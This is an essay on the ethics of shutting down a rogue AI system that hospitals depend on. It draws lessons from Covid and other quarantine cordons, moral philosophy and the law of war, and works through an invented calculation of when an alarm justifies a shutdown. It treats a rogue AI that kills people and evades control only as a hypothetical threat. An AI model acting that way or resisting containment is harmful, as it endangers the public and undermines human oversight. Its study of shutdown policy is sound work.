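China closed off Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and most of the surrounding province of Hubei soon afterward, to stop the spread of Covid. Public transportation stopped, shops closed and residents had to stay at home. The closures came at the start of the Lunar New Year holiday, when hundreds of millions of people visit their hometowns. *Trapped in a Quarantined City* describes a family who arrived in Huanggang, near Wuhan, on January 19 to see the children's grandmother and found within four days that they could not leave.

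Yan Cheng, a 17-year-old with cerebral palsy, could not move, speak or look after himself. His father, Yan Xiaowen, had brought him and his autistic younger brother from Wuhan to their ancestral village for the holiday. The father then developed a fever, and on January 23 or 24 the authorities took him and the younger boy into quarantine, while Yan Cheng stayed at home. On January 28 his father appealed for help on the social network Weibo, writing that his son had been alone for six days with nobody to bathe or change him and nothing to eat or drink. Yan Cheng died the next day.

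Accounts of the boy's care conflict. According to the South China Morning Post's *Communist officials fired after disabled Chinese boy died*, county investigators found that his father had entrusted him to village officials and doctors, who looked after him daily but "did not try their hardest". An online service for families of disabled children reported that an aunt had fed him three times and changed him twice in six days, and that poor health had kept her from doing more. The newspaper's first report, *Left at home for six days*, quoted a local official who denied that anyone would have left such a boy with nobody to look after him. The county fired the township's mayor and party secretary. Investigators had not yet determined the cause of death, so it is not certain that he died of neglect.

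When the authorities isolated a father whose disabled son depended on him to stay alive, they failed to make sure that anyone took his place. Isolating him was not a mistake. *Father whose disabled son died while he was quarantined with coronavirus* reports that he tested positive hours before his son died, and that he later said he had feared he would not survive.

Other people could no longer collect the medicines they depended on. In China, people with HIV normally collect one or three months' worth of drugs at a time from a designated clinic where their household is registered. *Antiretroviral treatment interruption among people living with HIV during COVID‐19 outbreak* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 5,084 of them, conducted through social media between February 5 and 17. The table compares the respondents in Hubei with the whole sample.

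| Supply of HIV drugs | All of China (5,084 people) | Hubei (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had missed at least one day of treatment | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Had under ten days' supply and no clear way to get more | 18.0% | 37.7% |
| Had nearly run out but obtained more in time | 14.4% | 18.8% |

Few people had missed treatment, and those who had typically missed three days. But people in Hubei were about twice as likely as others to be running out. The survey ended less than four weeks after Wuhan was locked down, when many would still have had pills left, so it doesn't show how many went without later. Across China, after adjustment for other differences, people in areas with citywide lockdowns or travel restrictions had 2.5 times the odds of an interruption (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.6). The respondents were volunteers with a median age of 31. Nearly all were men, and all could use social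 media. Older or more isolated patients may have fared worse.

The government had foreseen the problem and on January 26 allowed patients to collect a month's drugs from any local HIV clinic. But among the 1,782 people who had run out or nearly run out, 77% said they feared revealing their HIV status by asking for more, while 66% named the travel restrictions. Nearly half pretended to have another urgent illness, and only 5% disclosed their status and applied for permission to travel to a clinic. Many people will not use an exemption if they have to reveal a stigmatized disease to get it.

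### Melbourne's public housing towers, 2020

On the afternoon of July 4, 2020, police surrounded nine public housing towers in Melbourne and confined about 3,000 people to their apartments. By the previous night, health officials had linked almost two dozen Covid cases to three of the towers. Victoria's deputy chief health officer, who normally led the state's response to infectious diseases, was "terrified" of how fast the virus might spread in such crowded buildings.

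The Victorian Ombudsman's *Investigation into the detention and treatment of public housing residents* (2020) describes how the decision was made. At 11 a.m. senior health officials expected the lockdown to start about 36 hours later. A cabinet committee met at 1:45 p.m., and soon afterward the deputy chief health officer learned that the operation would begin that day. She had less than 15 minutes to review the orders and a human rights assessment, which did not seriously address whether less restrictive measures would work. The premier announced the lockdown at 4:08 p.m., effective immediately, and most residents found out about it when they saw the police.

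Some residents soon had no food or medication. The Ombudsman was generally satisfied with access to doctors and emergency treatment, but found that urgent requests for medicines stalled as they passed between agencies. Families and volunteers had to fetch some medicines. There were no qualified interpreters on the first evening, and written explanations in residents' own languages did not arrive until the fifth and sixth days. Residents could ask to leave on compassionate grounds, but nobody formally told them how. Residents of 33 Alfred Street had no outdoor exercise for the first week. Police then escorted some of them to a fenced area that residents compared to a cage, and officials quickly took the fences down.

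After five days of testing, officials lifted the lockdown at eight of the towers. At 33 Alfred Street, where about 11% of residents had tested positive, they kept more than 400 people confined for two weeks in total.

The Ombudsman accepted that a temporary lockdown of that building may have been appropriate, but concluded that imposing it without warning or preparation appeared to be unlawful and incompatible with the residents' right to humane treatment. The government disagreed, and only a court could have settled the question. She also recommended a public apology. A year after the lockdown, the residents had not received one, although the government had made some of the legal changes she wanted, according to the Victorian Ombudsman's *Public housing residents still waiting for an apology, Ombudsman says* (2021).

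### Did the cordons slow the disease?

The strongest case that a cordon helped comes from the lockdown of Melbourne's towers. The Ombudsman was highly critical of the lockdown but concluded that it had worked. By mid-July, infections in the towers were growing at a quarter of the average rate for Victoria. About 11% of residents at 33 Alfred Street had been infected, so the virus had not run out of people to infect. But officials also tested residents intensively, and there was no similar group of towers without a lockdown for comparison. It is also unclear whether starting the lockdown immediately helped. The deputy chief health officer told investigators that she was not convinced a day's delay would have made a "hugely significant" difference.

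In Liberia, cases doubled every 15 to 20 days during September, after the West Point cordon had ended. The cordon covered one neighborhood for 10 days in a national epidemic, so this growth does not prove that it failed. Time reported that the health ministry had not provided case figures for West Point, and nobody can estimate the cordon's effect without them. Pellecchia and colleagues concluded that coercion was counterproductive. Their interviews are good evidence of fear and evasion but did not measure transmission.

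The quarantine's effect on the villagers of Eyam depended partly on how plague spread. In *Epidemiological analysis of the Eyam plague outbreak of 1665–1666*, Whittles and Didelot (2016) fitted a mathematical model to the parish records and attributed three quarters of infections to other people and one quarter to rodents. If they are right, keeping villagers at home could have protected neighboring parishes while increasing the danger to the villagers. *Epidemiology of Plague* disputes both their reconstruction of households and their account of how people would have infected one another. Neither analysis compares the outcome with what would have happened if the villagers had been free to leave.

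The effect of the Hubei cordon is hard to isolate because the authorities also closed shops, stopped transportation and confined people to their homes at about the same time. Any of these measures could account for a later fall in cases. Researchers have disagreed about the quarantines during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. *Public perceptions of quarantine* describes some who considered them effective and others who thought them ineffective and inefficient.

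The evidence supports small cordons more than large ones. Morrow's objection to confining 10,000 people together because some might be infected holds for any disease that spreads from person to person. In Melbourne, testing let officials reduce the cordon from nine buildings to one within five days. Investigators responding to a rogue AI could similarly release a hospital from containment early if they had a reliable way to check its systems.

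### What quarantine did to people's mental health

During the SARS outbreak, more than 15,000 people in Toronto went into voluntary quarantine, mostly at home. *SARS Control and Psychological Effects of Quarantine, Toronto, Canada* (Hawryluck, Gold and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 129 of them online afterward. Their quarantines had typically lasted 10 days. On standard questionnaires, 28.9% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 31.2% had symptoms of depression.

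People who spent more than 10 days in quarantine scored about twice as high for post-traumatic stress as those who spent less (23.7 compared with 11.7, on a scale up to 88). People with household incomes below 40,000 Canadian dollars also scored about twice as high as those with incomes above 75,000 (24.2 compared with 11.8). All respondents described feeling isolated. Some said they could not shop for necessities or buy prescribed medicines. Afterward, 29% felt that other people were avoiding them.

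These figures cannot establish how common such distress was. Fewer than 1% of the people in quarantine responded, and the most distressed may have been either more or less likely than others to respond. Respondents had to know English and have access to a computer, so poorer people, who seemed to suffer most, were probably underrepresented. The questionnaires identify symptoms but cannot diagnose a disorder.

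Hull (2005) raised a more serious problem in a letter to the same journal. More than two thirds of the respondents were health workers, who might have been just as distressed without quarantine because they were treating a dangerous new disease and watching colleagues die. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of quarantine from those of the work. Hull also argued that the 85% who wore masks at home probably had symptoms, and so were worried about being ill. This argument is less convincing, because officials had told everyone in quarantine to wear a mask around others in the household.

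Later research is consistent with the survey. *Immediate and delayed psychological effects of province-wide lockdown and personal quarantine* cites a review of 24 studies that linked quarantine to post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression. Hull thought officials should provide emotional and social support whether or not quarantine causes these conditions, but he did not think distress was reason enough to hesitate when quarantine is needed.

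### Recurring failures

In both Monrovia and Melbourne, officials closed the boundary before arranging supplies. Delaying supplies harms the people inside and can also make the cordon fail. Pellecchia and colleagues found that food and water arrived so irregularly in Liberia that people had to break quarantine to get them. Similarly, a hospital that needs a disconnected AI system to treat its patients would have a reason to reconnect it before investigators had finished.

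A serious argument for giving no notice is that infected people might leave before the boundary closes, but Melbourne's officials did not apply it consistently. People across the road from 33 Alfred Street had nearly eight hours to prepare for their own, less severe, stay-at-home order. The Ombudsman attributed many of the problems in the towers to the lack of preparation time. The original 36 hours would have given officials a chance to find interpreters, organize medicines and talk to community leaders.

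Cordons also tended to enclose poor people or ethnic minorities. Prejudice is not always the reason, because disease spreads faster in crowded housing, and both West Point and the Melbourne towers were very crowded. But officials also treated people differently when the risk was similar, which is evidence of unfairness. San Francisco's cordon left out the houses of people who were not Chinese. In the Melbourne towers, most residents were law-abiding and many came from non-European backgrounds, and the Ombudsman found it unimaginable that officials would have policed a luxury apartment block the same way. In an AI shutdown, a boundary drawn around shared machines could similarly burden organizations that cannot afford their own.

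People who needed medical care or a carer also had no dependable way out. The exits that existed favored people with money or influence over people in need. The rector's children got out of Eyam, and the commissioner's family very nearly got out of West Point. Yan Cheng's father, by contrast, had to appeal to strangers on social media, and people with HIV had to lie about their illness.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

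A cordon restricts people more than an AI shutdown would. People inside cannot go to work, see their families or fetch their own food, while a patient whose hospital loses an AI model can still go to another hospital, if one has working systems. The deaths and distress in these five cases are therefore useful as evidence of what officials forget when they act in a hurry, but not as a forecast of what a shutdown would do.

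People inside a cordon are easier to find than patients served by an AI developer's customers. Melbourne's health department was also the towers' landlord, so it knew where everyone was supposed to live. Even so, it had failed to reach almost half of the households at 33 Alfred Street by phone when it stopped calling on July 10.

Cordons also depend on the cooperation of the people inside, who can slip out or hide the sick. Organizations could undermine an AI shutdown this way, though patients could not. A company that expected to lose its systems and get no help might be slow to report that a rogue model was running on them.

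The justification also differs. People are quarantined because they might infect others, but a patient in an emergency department cannot spread a rogue AI, even if the hospital's computers can. The patient would lose care purely to protect other people, and so has a stronger claim to substitute care than someone who may be carrying a disease. That claim rests on reciprocity, the duty to support and compensate people who bear a burden to protect others.

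Locking people in their homes is a graver wrong than withdrawing a service that drafts letters, but not than withdrawing one that someone's life depends on. Yan Cheng's situation was closer to the patient's than to that of most people in a cordon, because the danger to him came from losing the person who fed him. The authorities had good reason to isolate his father, but they still had a duty to make sure Yan Cheng was fed.

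## When is it right to harm dependent people to stop a greater danger?

The officials who isolated Yan Cheng's father could have protected the public and still fed the boy. A developer or government that stops a widely used AI system may have no such option, because some patients could die however well everyone prepares. Philosophers have long argued about such choices. Kamm (2024) asks whether officials may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city toward a country town with few people in it, even if it would be wrong to save the city by killing people in some other way. A shutdown is harder to classify because it removes something that was keeping people safe, rather than sending the danger toward anyone.

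### Killing patients or ceasing to help them

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard imagines a rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. The rescuer may drive past a third man in the path of a rolling boulder if the two would die were he to stop, but he may not push the boulder onto the third man to clear the road. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the cases differ because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

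If the developer shuts down the hospital model at midnight and a patient dies of a drug combination that the pharmacist missed, the developer has acted, but the drugs caused the death. *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (McMahan, 1993) discusses a similar case, in which someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter has placed a net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets the jumper die.

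According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, his rule is that withdrawing aid counts as letting someone die only if the person withdrawing the aid also provided it, and the aid either needs something more from that person or has not yet taken effect. A machine that runs by itself can still need something more from its owner, because it may draw continuously on the owner's resources.

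By this rule, a developer that stops a model on its own servers lets the hospitals' patients die, because the developer supplies the machines and electricity behind every answer. If a hospital ran a downloaded copy on its own computers, a developer that disabled it remotely would be more like the jumper's enemy. A hospital that switches off its own tool is withdrawing its own aid. A government that orders a utility to cut a data center's power has usually provided nothing, so it kills unless it acts on the provider's behalf, which it could hardly claim if the provider objected. Ireland's health service was also a public body, but it switched off systems that it ran itself.

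Letting someone die can still be very wrong. McMahan accepts that a mother who starves her baby lets it die, and nobody thinks this excuses her. Hospitals have a similar duty of care to their patients, so they could not defend a careless shutdown by pointing out that the tool was theirs.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue that withdrawing working life support always causes death, whoever owns it. They suspect McMahan of calling some withdrawals "letting die" because he already thinks them permissible. His rule also has the odd result that someone who empties an aquarium lets the fish he bred die, but kills one that slipped in from the sea. It would be just as odd if turning off the same computer counted as killing a patient or letting the patient die depending on whether a developer or an official did it.

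Ownership is also less clear for a commercial service than for a firefighter's net. The hospitals have paid for the model and may have a right to it until their contract ends. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think the wrongness of taking away a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. On their view, breaking the contract is harder to justify than declining to renew it.

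Long dependence weakens the developer's position further. Persson and Savulescu describe a machine that gives a dying patient a drug to which the body adapts so thoroughly that stopping it causes a fatal shock. Switching off this machine kills the patient, because it creates a new cause of death. Entrenchment, the degree to which an AI system is built into services that society cannot easily do without, can have a similar effect. A hospital that dismissed its night pharmacists because a model checks prescriptions is more dangerous without the model than it was before buying it, so stopping the model does more than end a benefit.

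Barry and Øverland treat removing a barrier to harm as a category of its own, between doing harm and merely allowing it. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, people should be willing to give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing such a barrier, and more to avoid removing it than to avoid merely allowing harm. This view seems to fit shutdowns better than a simple choice between doing and allowing. Even McMahan ends his article with doubts, because he finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of a life that will be lost.

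### The developer's part in the danger

Unlike a firefighter, a developer whose model has gone rogue helped create the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Hanna argues that the poisoner must warn this person even if the poisoner could instead save five strangers from drowning. But the poisoner may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink.

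The comparison is harsh, since developers do not usually release models to hurt anyone. Still, it suggests that a developer has a stronger duty than an outsider to stop its own model, but that this duty does not entitle it to sacrifice patients freely. A developer that left a rogue model running for the revenue would be in a morally worse position. Quinn thinks a passenger who could stop a train, but lets it crush someone because it is taking him where he wants to go, has killed that person. Woollard argues that how such ideas apply to machine designers depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist.

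A developer can therefore justify stopping the model more easily than a government that neither built nor runs it, and would find it harder to justify leaving the model on. This is a reason for the developer to act first, in addition to its ability to act faster and more precisely.

### Harm as a side effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, whether it is permissible to cause harm depends partly on what the person intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives Joseph Mangan's version, which allows an act with one good and one bad effect on four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting it. Bombing a weapons factory while foreseeing that some civilians will die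 may meet these conditions, but bombing civilians to break the enemy's morale does not.

The midnight shutdown meets the first three conditions fairly easily. Turning off software is not wrong in itself, the developer wants the agents to stop, and they would stop even if no patient were harmed. If a government instead cut off hospitals so that public anger would force a company to hand over its passwords, it would fail the third condition, because the patients' suffering would be its means of getting the passwords.

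Good intentions are not enough to justify harm. For example, they could never justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small. A developer that refused to pay for emergency staff at the hospitals it was about to disconnect would fail this test, even if it wished the patients well.

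It is also hard to separate the intended act from its side effects. Stopping the model everywhere includes stopping it at the hospitals, so the developer can hardly claim to intend one and merely foresee the other. A patient's death is less directly tied to the shutdown, because it also depends on a missed drug combination or a slow diagnosis. Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect is better suited to this problem. He asks whether the plan works by deliberately involving the victims, and stopping the agents does not require the patients' involvement.

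People's descriptions of intentions are unreliable too. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a harmful result intentional when they disapprove of it. Those who think a shutdown was justified would therefore tend to call the deaths a side effect, while its opponents would tend to call them deliberate. Neither description would help much in deciding who was right.

The most damaging criticism is that the fourth condition requires a grave enough reason but doesn't specify how grave. Most of the disagreement about a real shutdown would be over whether the reason was grave enough, because hardly anyone would accuse a developer of wanting patients to die.

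### Harm as the lesser evil

A lesser-evil justification is the claim that something more important overrides a patient's right not to be harmed. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) explains that the one person keeps the right not to be killed, so turning the trolley is justified only if the good it does is substantially greater than the harm. By the same standard, McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that killing a bystander as a side effect of saving one victim is disproportionate, because the bystander's death is not substantially less bad than the victim's would be.

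Philosophers disagree about whether someone with such a justification must act on it. *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, 2022) sets out Helen Frowe's argument that they almost always must. Frowe starts from the principle that people must minimize harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost. Turning the trolley overrides the one person's right but does not violate it, since the justification makes turning it permissible, so the bystander must turn it. A developer in the same position would be wrong to hesitate, and losing revenue would not be a good reason to do so.

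Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the reasons on each side may be only roughly balanced. Someone torn between careers in law and philosophy would not usually choose law just because the firm offered slightly more money. Similarly, if saving five people does not clearly outweigh killing one, saving six may not either. As an illustration, they suggest that killing one person as a side effect might be forbidden if it saves fewer than three, optional if it saves three to 15, and required beyond that. Killing someone as a means might require saving at least 100. No evidence supports these numbers, but the idea of a middle range where either choice is permissible is plausible. Two conscientious officials could face the same alarm and choose differently without either doing wrong.

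Double effect and lesser evil both allow the developer to cause some deaths as a side effect of an ordinary shutdown that prevents many more, if it does what it can to reduce the deaths it causes. They disagree about the government that uses patients as leverage. Double effect, in its traditional Catholic form, forbids this whatever the stakes, while a lesser-evil justification could permit it if enough lives depended on it. Lesser evil also implies more clearly that the people harmed may be owed something afterward, because a right of theirs was overridden.

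### What the law of war asks of commanders

Military lawyers have turned these ideas into rules that commanders can follow under pressure. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and customary law both contain rules on harm to civilians from attacks on lawful targets. The law of war would not normally apply when a company shuts down an AI system, but the problem is similar enough for the rules to be a useful model.

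| Source | What it asks of a commander | A possible equivalent for a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Do not stop a service if the harm would be excessive compared with the danger it is expected to prevent |
| Article 57 | Check the target, take feasible precautions, and call off the attack if it proves to be a mistake | Confirm that the system is rogue, protect patients, and restore service if the alarm was false |
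| Article 57 and customary Rule 20 | Give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it | Warn hospitals unless doing so would defeat the purpose |
| Customary Rule 24 | Move civilians away from military targets as far as feasible | Keep patient services off machines that responders may have to stop |
| Article 54 | Do not destroy food or water supplies in order to deny them to civilians | Do not cut off essential services to put pressure on anyone |

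The usual philosophical arguments about bombing leave out warning and moving people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of double effect. A commander who weighed the deaths correctly could still break the law by failing to warn people who could have left. Officials would make the same mistake if they stopped a hospital service with half an hour's notice when they could safely have given three hours, even if the shutdown saved lives overall.

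Article 54 allows attacks on supplies that directly support enemy military action, but never an attack that would leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move away. No military advantage overrides this limit. A similar minimum for shutdowns might forbid any order that left a population without drinking water or emergency care, even if the order was expected to save more lives than it took. But a rogue AI could conceivably threaten more people than any single military target does, and an absolute limit would then protect thousands of people while leaving millions in danger. An official might reasonably treat the minimum as a very strong presumption and require far better evidence before overriding it.

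Article 51 does not define "excessive", much as double effect does not define a "grave reason". A commander has to compare dead civilians with a captured bridge, which have no common unit. Someone ordering a shutdown can often compare deaths with deaths, and so has less excuse for leaving the comparison vague.

### When the threat sits among the vulnerable

Fighters sometimes use civilians as involuntary human shields, holding them near a military target so that the enemy will hesitate to attack. Patients could be in a similar position if a rogue system were running on their hospital's servers, or if it were a version of a model that thousands of hospitals used.

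Giving the system immunity would be a mistake. Nobody could then stop the systems society most depends on, and companies would have a reason to make their products indispensable. Ignoring the patients would also be wrong, because they did not put the system there. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions rules out both approaches. It forbids using civilians to make a place immune from attack, but one side's violation does not release the other from its duties toward those civilians. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, even a hospital that fighters misuse for attacks loses its protection only after a warning, normally with a reasonable time limit, is ignored.

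The ethics of self-defense support the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defense describes a man who can stop an attacker only with a grenade that will also hurt an innocent bystander. Unlike the attacker, the bystander has lost none of his protection against harm, so harming him is proportionate only if the good achieved considerably exceeds the harm.

Shields' deaths should count in full even when someone else is to blame for putting them in danger, because a patient's life is worth the same whoever is at fault. Counting their deaths for less is especially hard to justify with AI, because usually no enemy will have placed the patients there. A company will have sold the model to the hospital openly, perhaps with the government's encouragement, and the people who order the shutdown may be partly responsible for the lack of a fallback.

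Philosophers have considered defenders who limit their own options, such as a victim who destroys his stun gun and then has only a lethal weapon to use against an attacker. Jonas Haeg argues that past decisions like this make defense harder to justify when the attacker is not to blame, though not necessarily wrong. The patients are not even attackers, so a developer that sold to hospitals without planning for a shutdown bears even more responsibility. That responsibility does not make it right to leave a deadly system running, but the developer cannot treat the deaths as simple bad luck.

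### A worked example

Suppose an alarm suggests that a rogue system is about to kill people. All the figures here are invented. The alarm has a 20% chance of being true (p = 0.2). If it is true, the system will kill 1,000 people (L) unless someone stops it. A shutdown would avert 90% of those deaths (e = 0.9), but it would also kill 40 dependent people (C). This last figure is not far from the earlier rough estimate of 30 deaths if twelve hospitals lost all their systems. By the earlier formula, with L and e in place of D and s, acting saves lives on balance if

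p × e × L > C.

The left side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 180, so acting saves an expected 140 lives after subtracting the 40. The probability at which acting and waiting cost the same number of lives is

p = C ÷ (e × L) = 40 ÷ 900, or about 4.4%.

A lesser-evil justification requires a substantial improvement, and saving 41 people by killing 40 would not be one. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's illustrative numbers give some idea of how large the improvement must be.

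| Expected lives saved for each person killed | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| More than 1 (saves lives on balance) | Above 4.4% |
| At least 3 (permissible) | 13.3% or more |
| More than 15 (required) | Above 66.7% |

At 20%, the shutdown saves 4.5 people for each one it kills, so it is permissible but not required. On Frowe's view, almost no shutdowns are permissible without also being required, so if three to one is enough to permit this one, the developer must carry it out. The monitor's alarm described earlier had a 9% chance of being true, which is above the break-even point but below the three-to-one standard. An official who looked only at total deaths would therefore act on the alarm, unlike one who took the patients' rights seriously.

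Critics could reject two assumptions behind this table. The first is that a ratio meant for killing one person can be scaled up, and the second is that a 20% chance of saving 900 people is equivalent to saving 180 for certain. In the trolley case everyone knows who will die on each track, whereas here the 40 deaths are nearly certain and there is an 80% chance that the shutdown will save nobody. This uncertainty is a reason to set the standard higher than three to one when the evidence is poor.

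Responders can also try to improve the evidence before they act. Suppose they could find out immediately and with certainty whether the alarm was true. They would then shut the system down only in the 20% of cases where it was, saving an expected 0.2 × (900 − 40) = 172 lives. That is 32 more than if they acted at once, because they would avoid 40 needless deaths in the 80% of cases where the alarm was false.

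Checking an alarm properly takes time, and a real rogue system would keep killing people in the meantime. In this example, waiting is worthwhile as long as fewer than 160 people would die during the delay if the alarm turns out to be true. Responders could investigate for about three hours if the system would kill 50 people an hour, but they would have no time to investigate if it would kill 1,000 within minutes.

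Checks can also be wrong. A check that missed 10% of real incidents and wrongly confirmed 10% of false alarms would save about 12 lives instead of 32, even if it took no time. If it missed more than about one in six real incidents, responders would save more people by ignoring it and acting at once. A hurried investigation that finds nothing therefore provides little reassurance.

Hospitals can prepare while investigators work, since an unnecessary warning does far less harm than an unnecessary shutdown. If three hours' notice halved the deaths from the shutdown, it would save 20 people whether or not the alarm was true.

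### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts all deaths equally, so it does not show that a shutdown can make almost everyone slightly safer by putting a small group of sick people in much greater danger. Suppose the system's 1,000 victims would come from a region of a million people, while all 40 deaths from the shutdown would occur among 2,400 hospital inpatients. The shutdown would lower an average resident's risk of death from 0.02% to 0.006%, but raise an inpatient's risk from 0.02% to about 1.7%.

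Hospital patients cannot vote on an urgent shutdown of an AI system they depend on, but we can ask whether they would have had reason to agree to it beforehand. Kamm's *Trolley Problem and Aggression* discusses a proposal by Pincione, who compares governments to a bystander at the trolley's switch. One of his conditions for turning the trolley is that, beforehand, doing so was in the interest of everyone it might threaten, because it gave each person the best chance of surviving. The shutdown would meet this condition if nobody knew who would be in hospital, but it does not once the patients are already there.

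Governments could make a better case for a shutdown rule if they adopted it publicly in advance, when most people don't know whether it would protect or harm them. But someone who has needed a ventilator for years already knows that a shutdown would put him at risk. A fair rule would have to give people like him more protection than the average resident would think worth providing.

Some dependent people would also benefit from the shutdown, because the rogue system might otherwise have harmed them too. Eggert (2018), in *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that in military rescues, standing to benefit does not make it permissible to expose someone to greater risk than other innocent people. The argument for imposing extra risk on people who benefit is even weaker in the example, since everyone in the region gets the same protection and the patients suffer nearly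 all of the harm from the shutdown.

Quinn argues that rights should count separately from the total of gains and losses. If others could kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, the person's body would in effect belong to the community, and a patient would have no real say over what others did to him. This does not rule out a shutdown, but it helps explain why preventing only as much harm as the shutdown causes is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers go further and think that people may forcibly resist harm even when it is justified as the lesser evil. If they are right, a hospital might also be justified in disobeying a justified shutdown order for an hour to move its patients to safety.

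How an adviser presents the numbers could also sway the decision. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people chose between treatments for a disease that would kill 600. When the researchers described one option as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they described it as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. An official who hears that a shutdown "saves 180" may decide differently from one who hears that it "kills 40", so an adviser should give both figures.

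### What dependent people are owed afterward

The duty of reciprocity holds even if nobody has done wrong. If a shutdown saves a region by taking away 2,400 patients' care, the region has benefited from their loss and should help make up for it.

Reciprocity can justify compensating the patients even if harming them was right, because they were harmed for other people's safety. One objection is that a justified harm leaves nothing to repair. On the usual model, someone who suffers a justified harm has still been wronged, but a philosopher interviewed in 3:16 AM's *On Permissible Killing* rejects that model. Reciprocity applies whether or not the patients were wronged, so it is a sturdier basis for compensation than a disputed theory of rights.

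A government might also argue that it owes nothing to patients whom the shutdown left better off, because the rogue system would otherwise have killed them. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, answers this argument for military rescues. She thinks the right comparison is sometimes with what would have happened if people had acted as they ought to, rather than if there had been no rescue. Applied to a shutdown, this would mean that an injured patient is much worse off than if the developer had kept control of its model, or if the hospital had kept a working fallback.

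Eggert also argues that the duty to compensate need not fall on those who caused the harm. This matters for shutdowns because an official who expected to pay for every death might wait too long, and a developer might hide an incident to avoid paying. A public fund could pay patients promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. If nobody was at fault, the public would bear the cost, since the shutdown protected them.

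Most of what reciprocity requires must be provided before or during the shutdown, because compensation cannot help a patient who has died. For the twelve hospitals, it would mean extra pharmacists that night, transport to other hospitals, and someone to check on patients at home. A developer or government that knows it may have to stop a model can arrange this help in advance, which officials in Melbourne and Monrovia failed to do.

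## Must responders use the least restrictive means?

A shutdown that saves far more people than it kills can still be wrong if a milder measure would have saved them too. Under the least-restrictive-means principle, officials must choose the way of achieving their aim that burdens people least. Hardly anyone disputes this when the milder measure works just as well, but suspending one account is seldom as sure to stop a rogue system as closing a cloud region. Feldgoise and colleagues advise decision-makers to find the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident, but they do not say what to do if the mildest measure will only probably halt it.

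### From teachers' affidavits to epidemics

B. T. Shelton had taught in Little Rock, Arkansas, for 25 years when officials told him in 1959 that he must list every organization he had joined or regularly supported in the past five years. A new state law required this of all teachers in public schools and colleges. Shelton belonged to the NAACP, a civil rights organization. He refused, and the school district did not renew his contract.

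In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority accepted that Arkansas could investigate whether its teachers were fit to teach. But they struck down the state's disclosure law because it made every teacher list every organizational tie, including ties to churches and political parties that had nothing to do with the job. They held that even for a legitimate purpose, a state may not "broadly stifle fundamental personal liberties" when it can achieve the purpose more narrowly. According to Middle Tennessee State University's article on the case, this became known as the least restrictive means test.

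The majority did not ask whether a narrower law would have worked as well. They also noted that courts had given officials more leeway, for the sake of efficiency, in cases raising other constitutional issues. The test therefore began as strong protection for a few liberties, and nobody then presented it as a rule for every kind of burden. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, thought judges should consider milder alternatives whenever they decide if a measure is reasonable, but he denied that this was a special rule.

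In 1984, experts in international law drafted a similar requirement for the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* requires a state that limits a right to use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires, to justify the limitation, and to let people challenge its abuse. When a government suspends rights in a grave emergency, the severity, duration and geographic scope of each measure must be strictly necessary. A cutoff can therefore be excessive because it lasts too long or covers too wide an area, even if some cutoff was justified.

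The ethicist James Childress and his colleagues brought the principle into public health in 2002 with an influential framework, which Allen and Selgelid (2017) examine in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*. Under the framework, a measure that infringes on something morally important must be effective, proportionate and necessary, it must infringe as little as possible, and officials must justify it publicly. For example, if paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment would work as well as locking them up, officials should pay them.

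Ross Upshur proposed a shorter set of principles in the same year. Under his principles, officials may restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others, and they must use the least restrictive means, support the people who bear the burden, and make decisions openly. As Allen and Selgelid point out, Upshur's least-restrictive-means rule concerns only restrictions on liberty, whereas the version from Childress and colleagues covers any moral harm, including unfairness and loss of privacy. The broader version suits an AI shutdown better. If a hospital loses a patient's records, she is in more danger but still has the same liberty, so a rule about liberty alone would hardly protect her.

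### How the principle differs from proportionality

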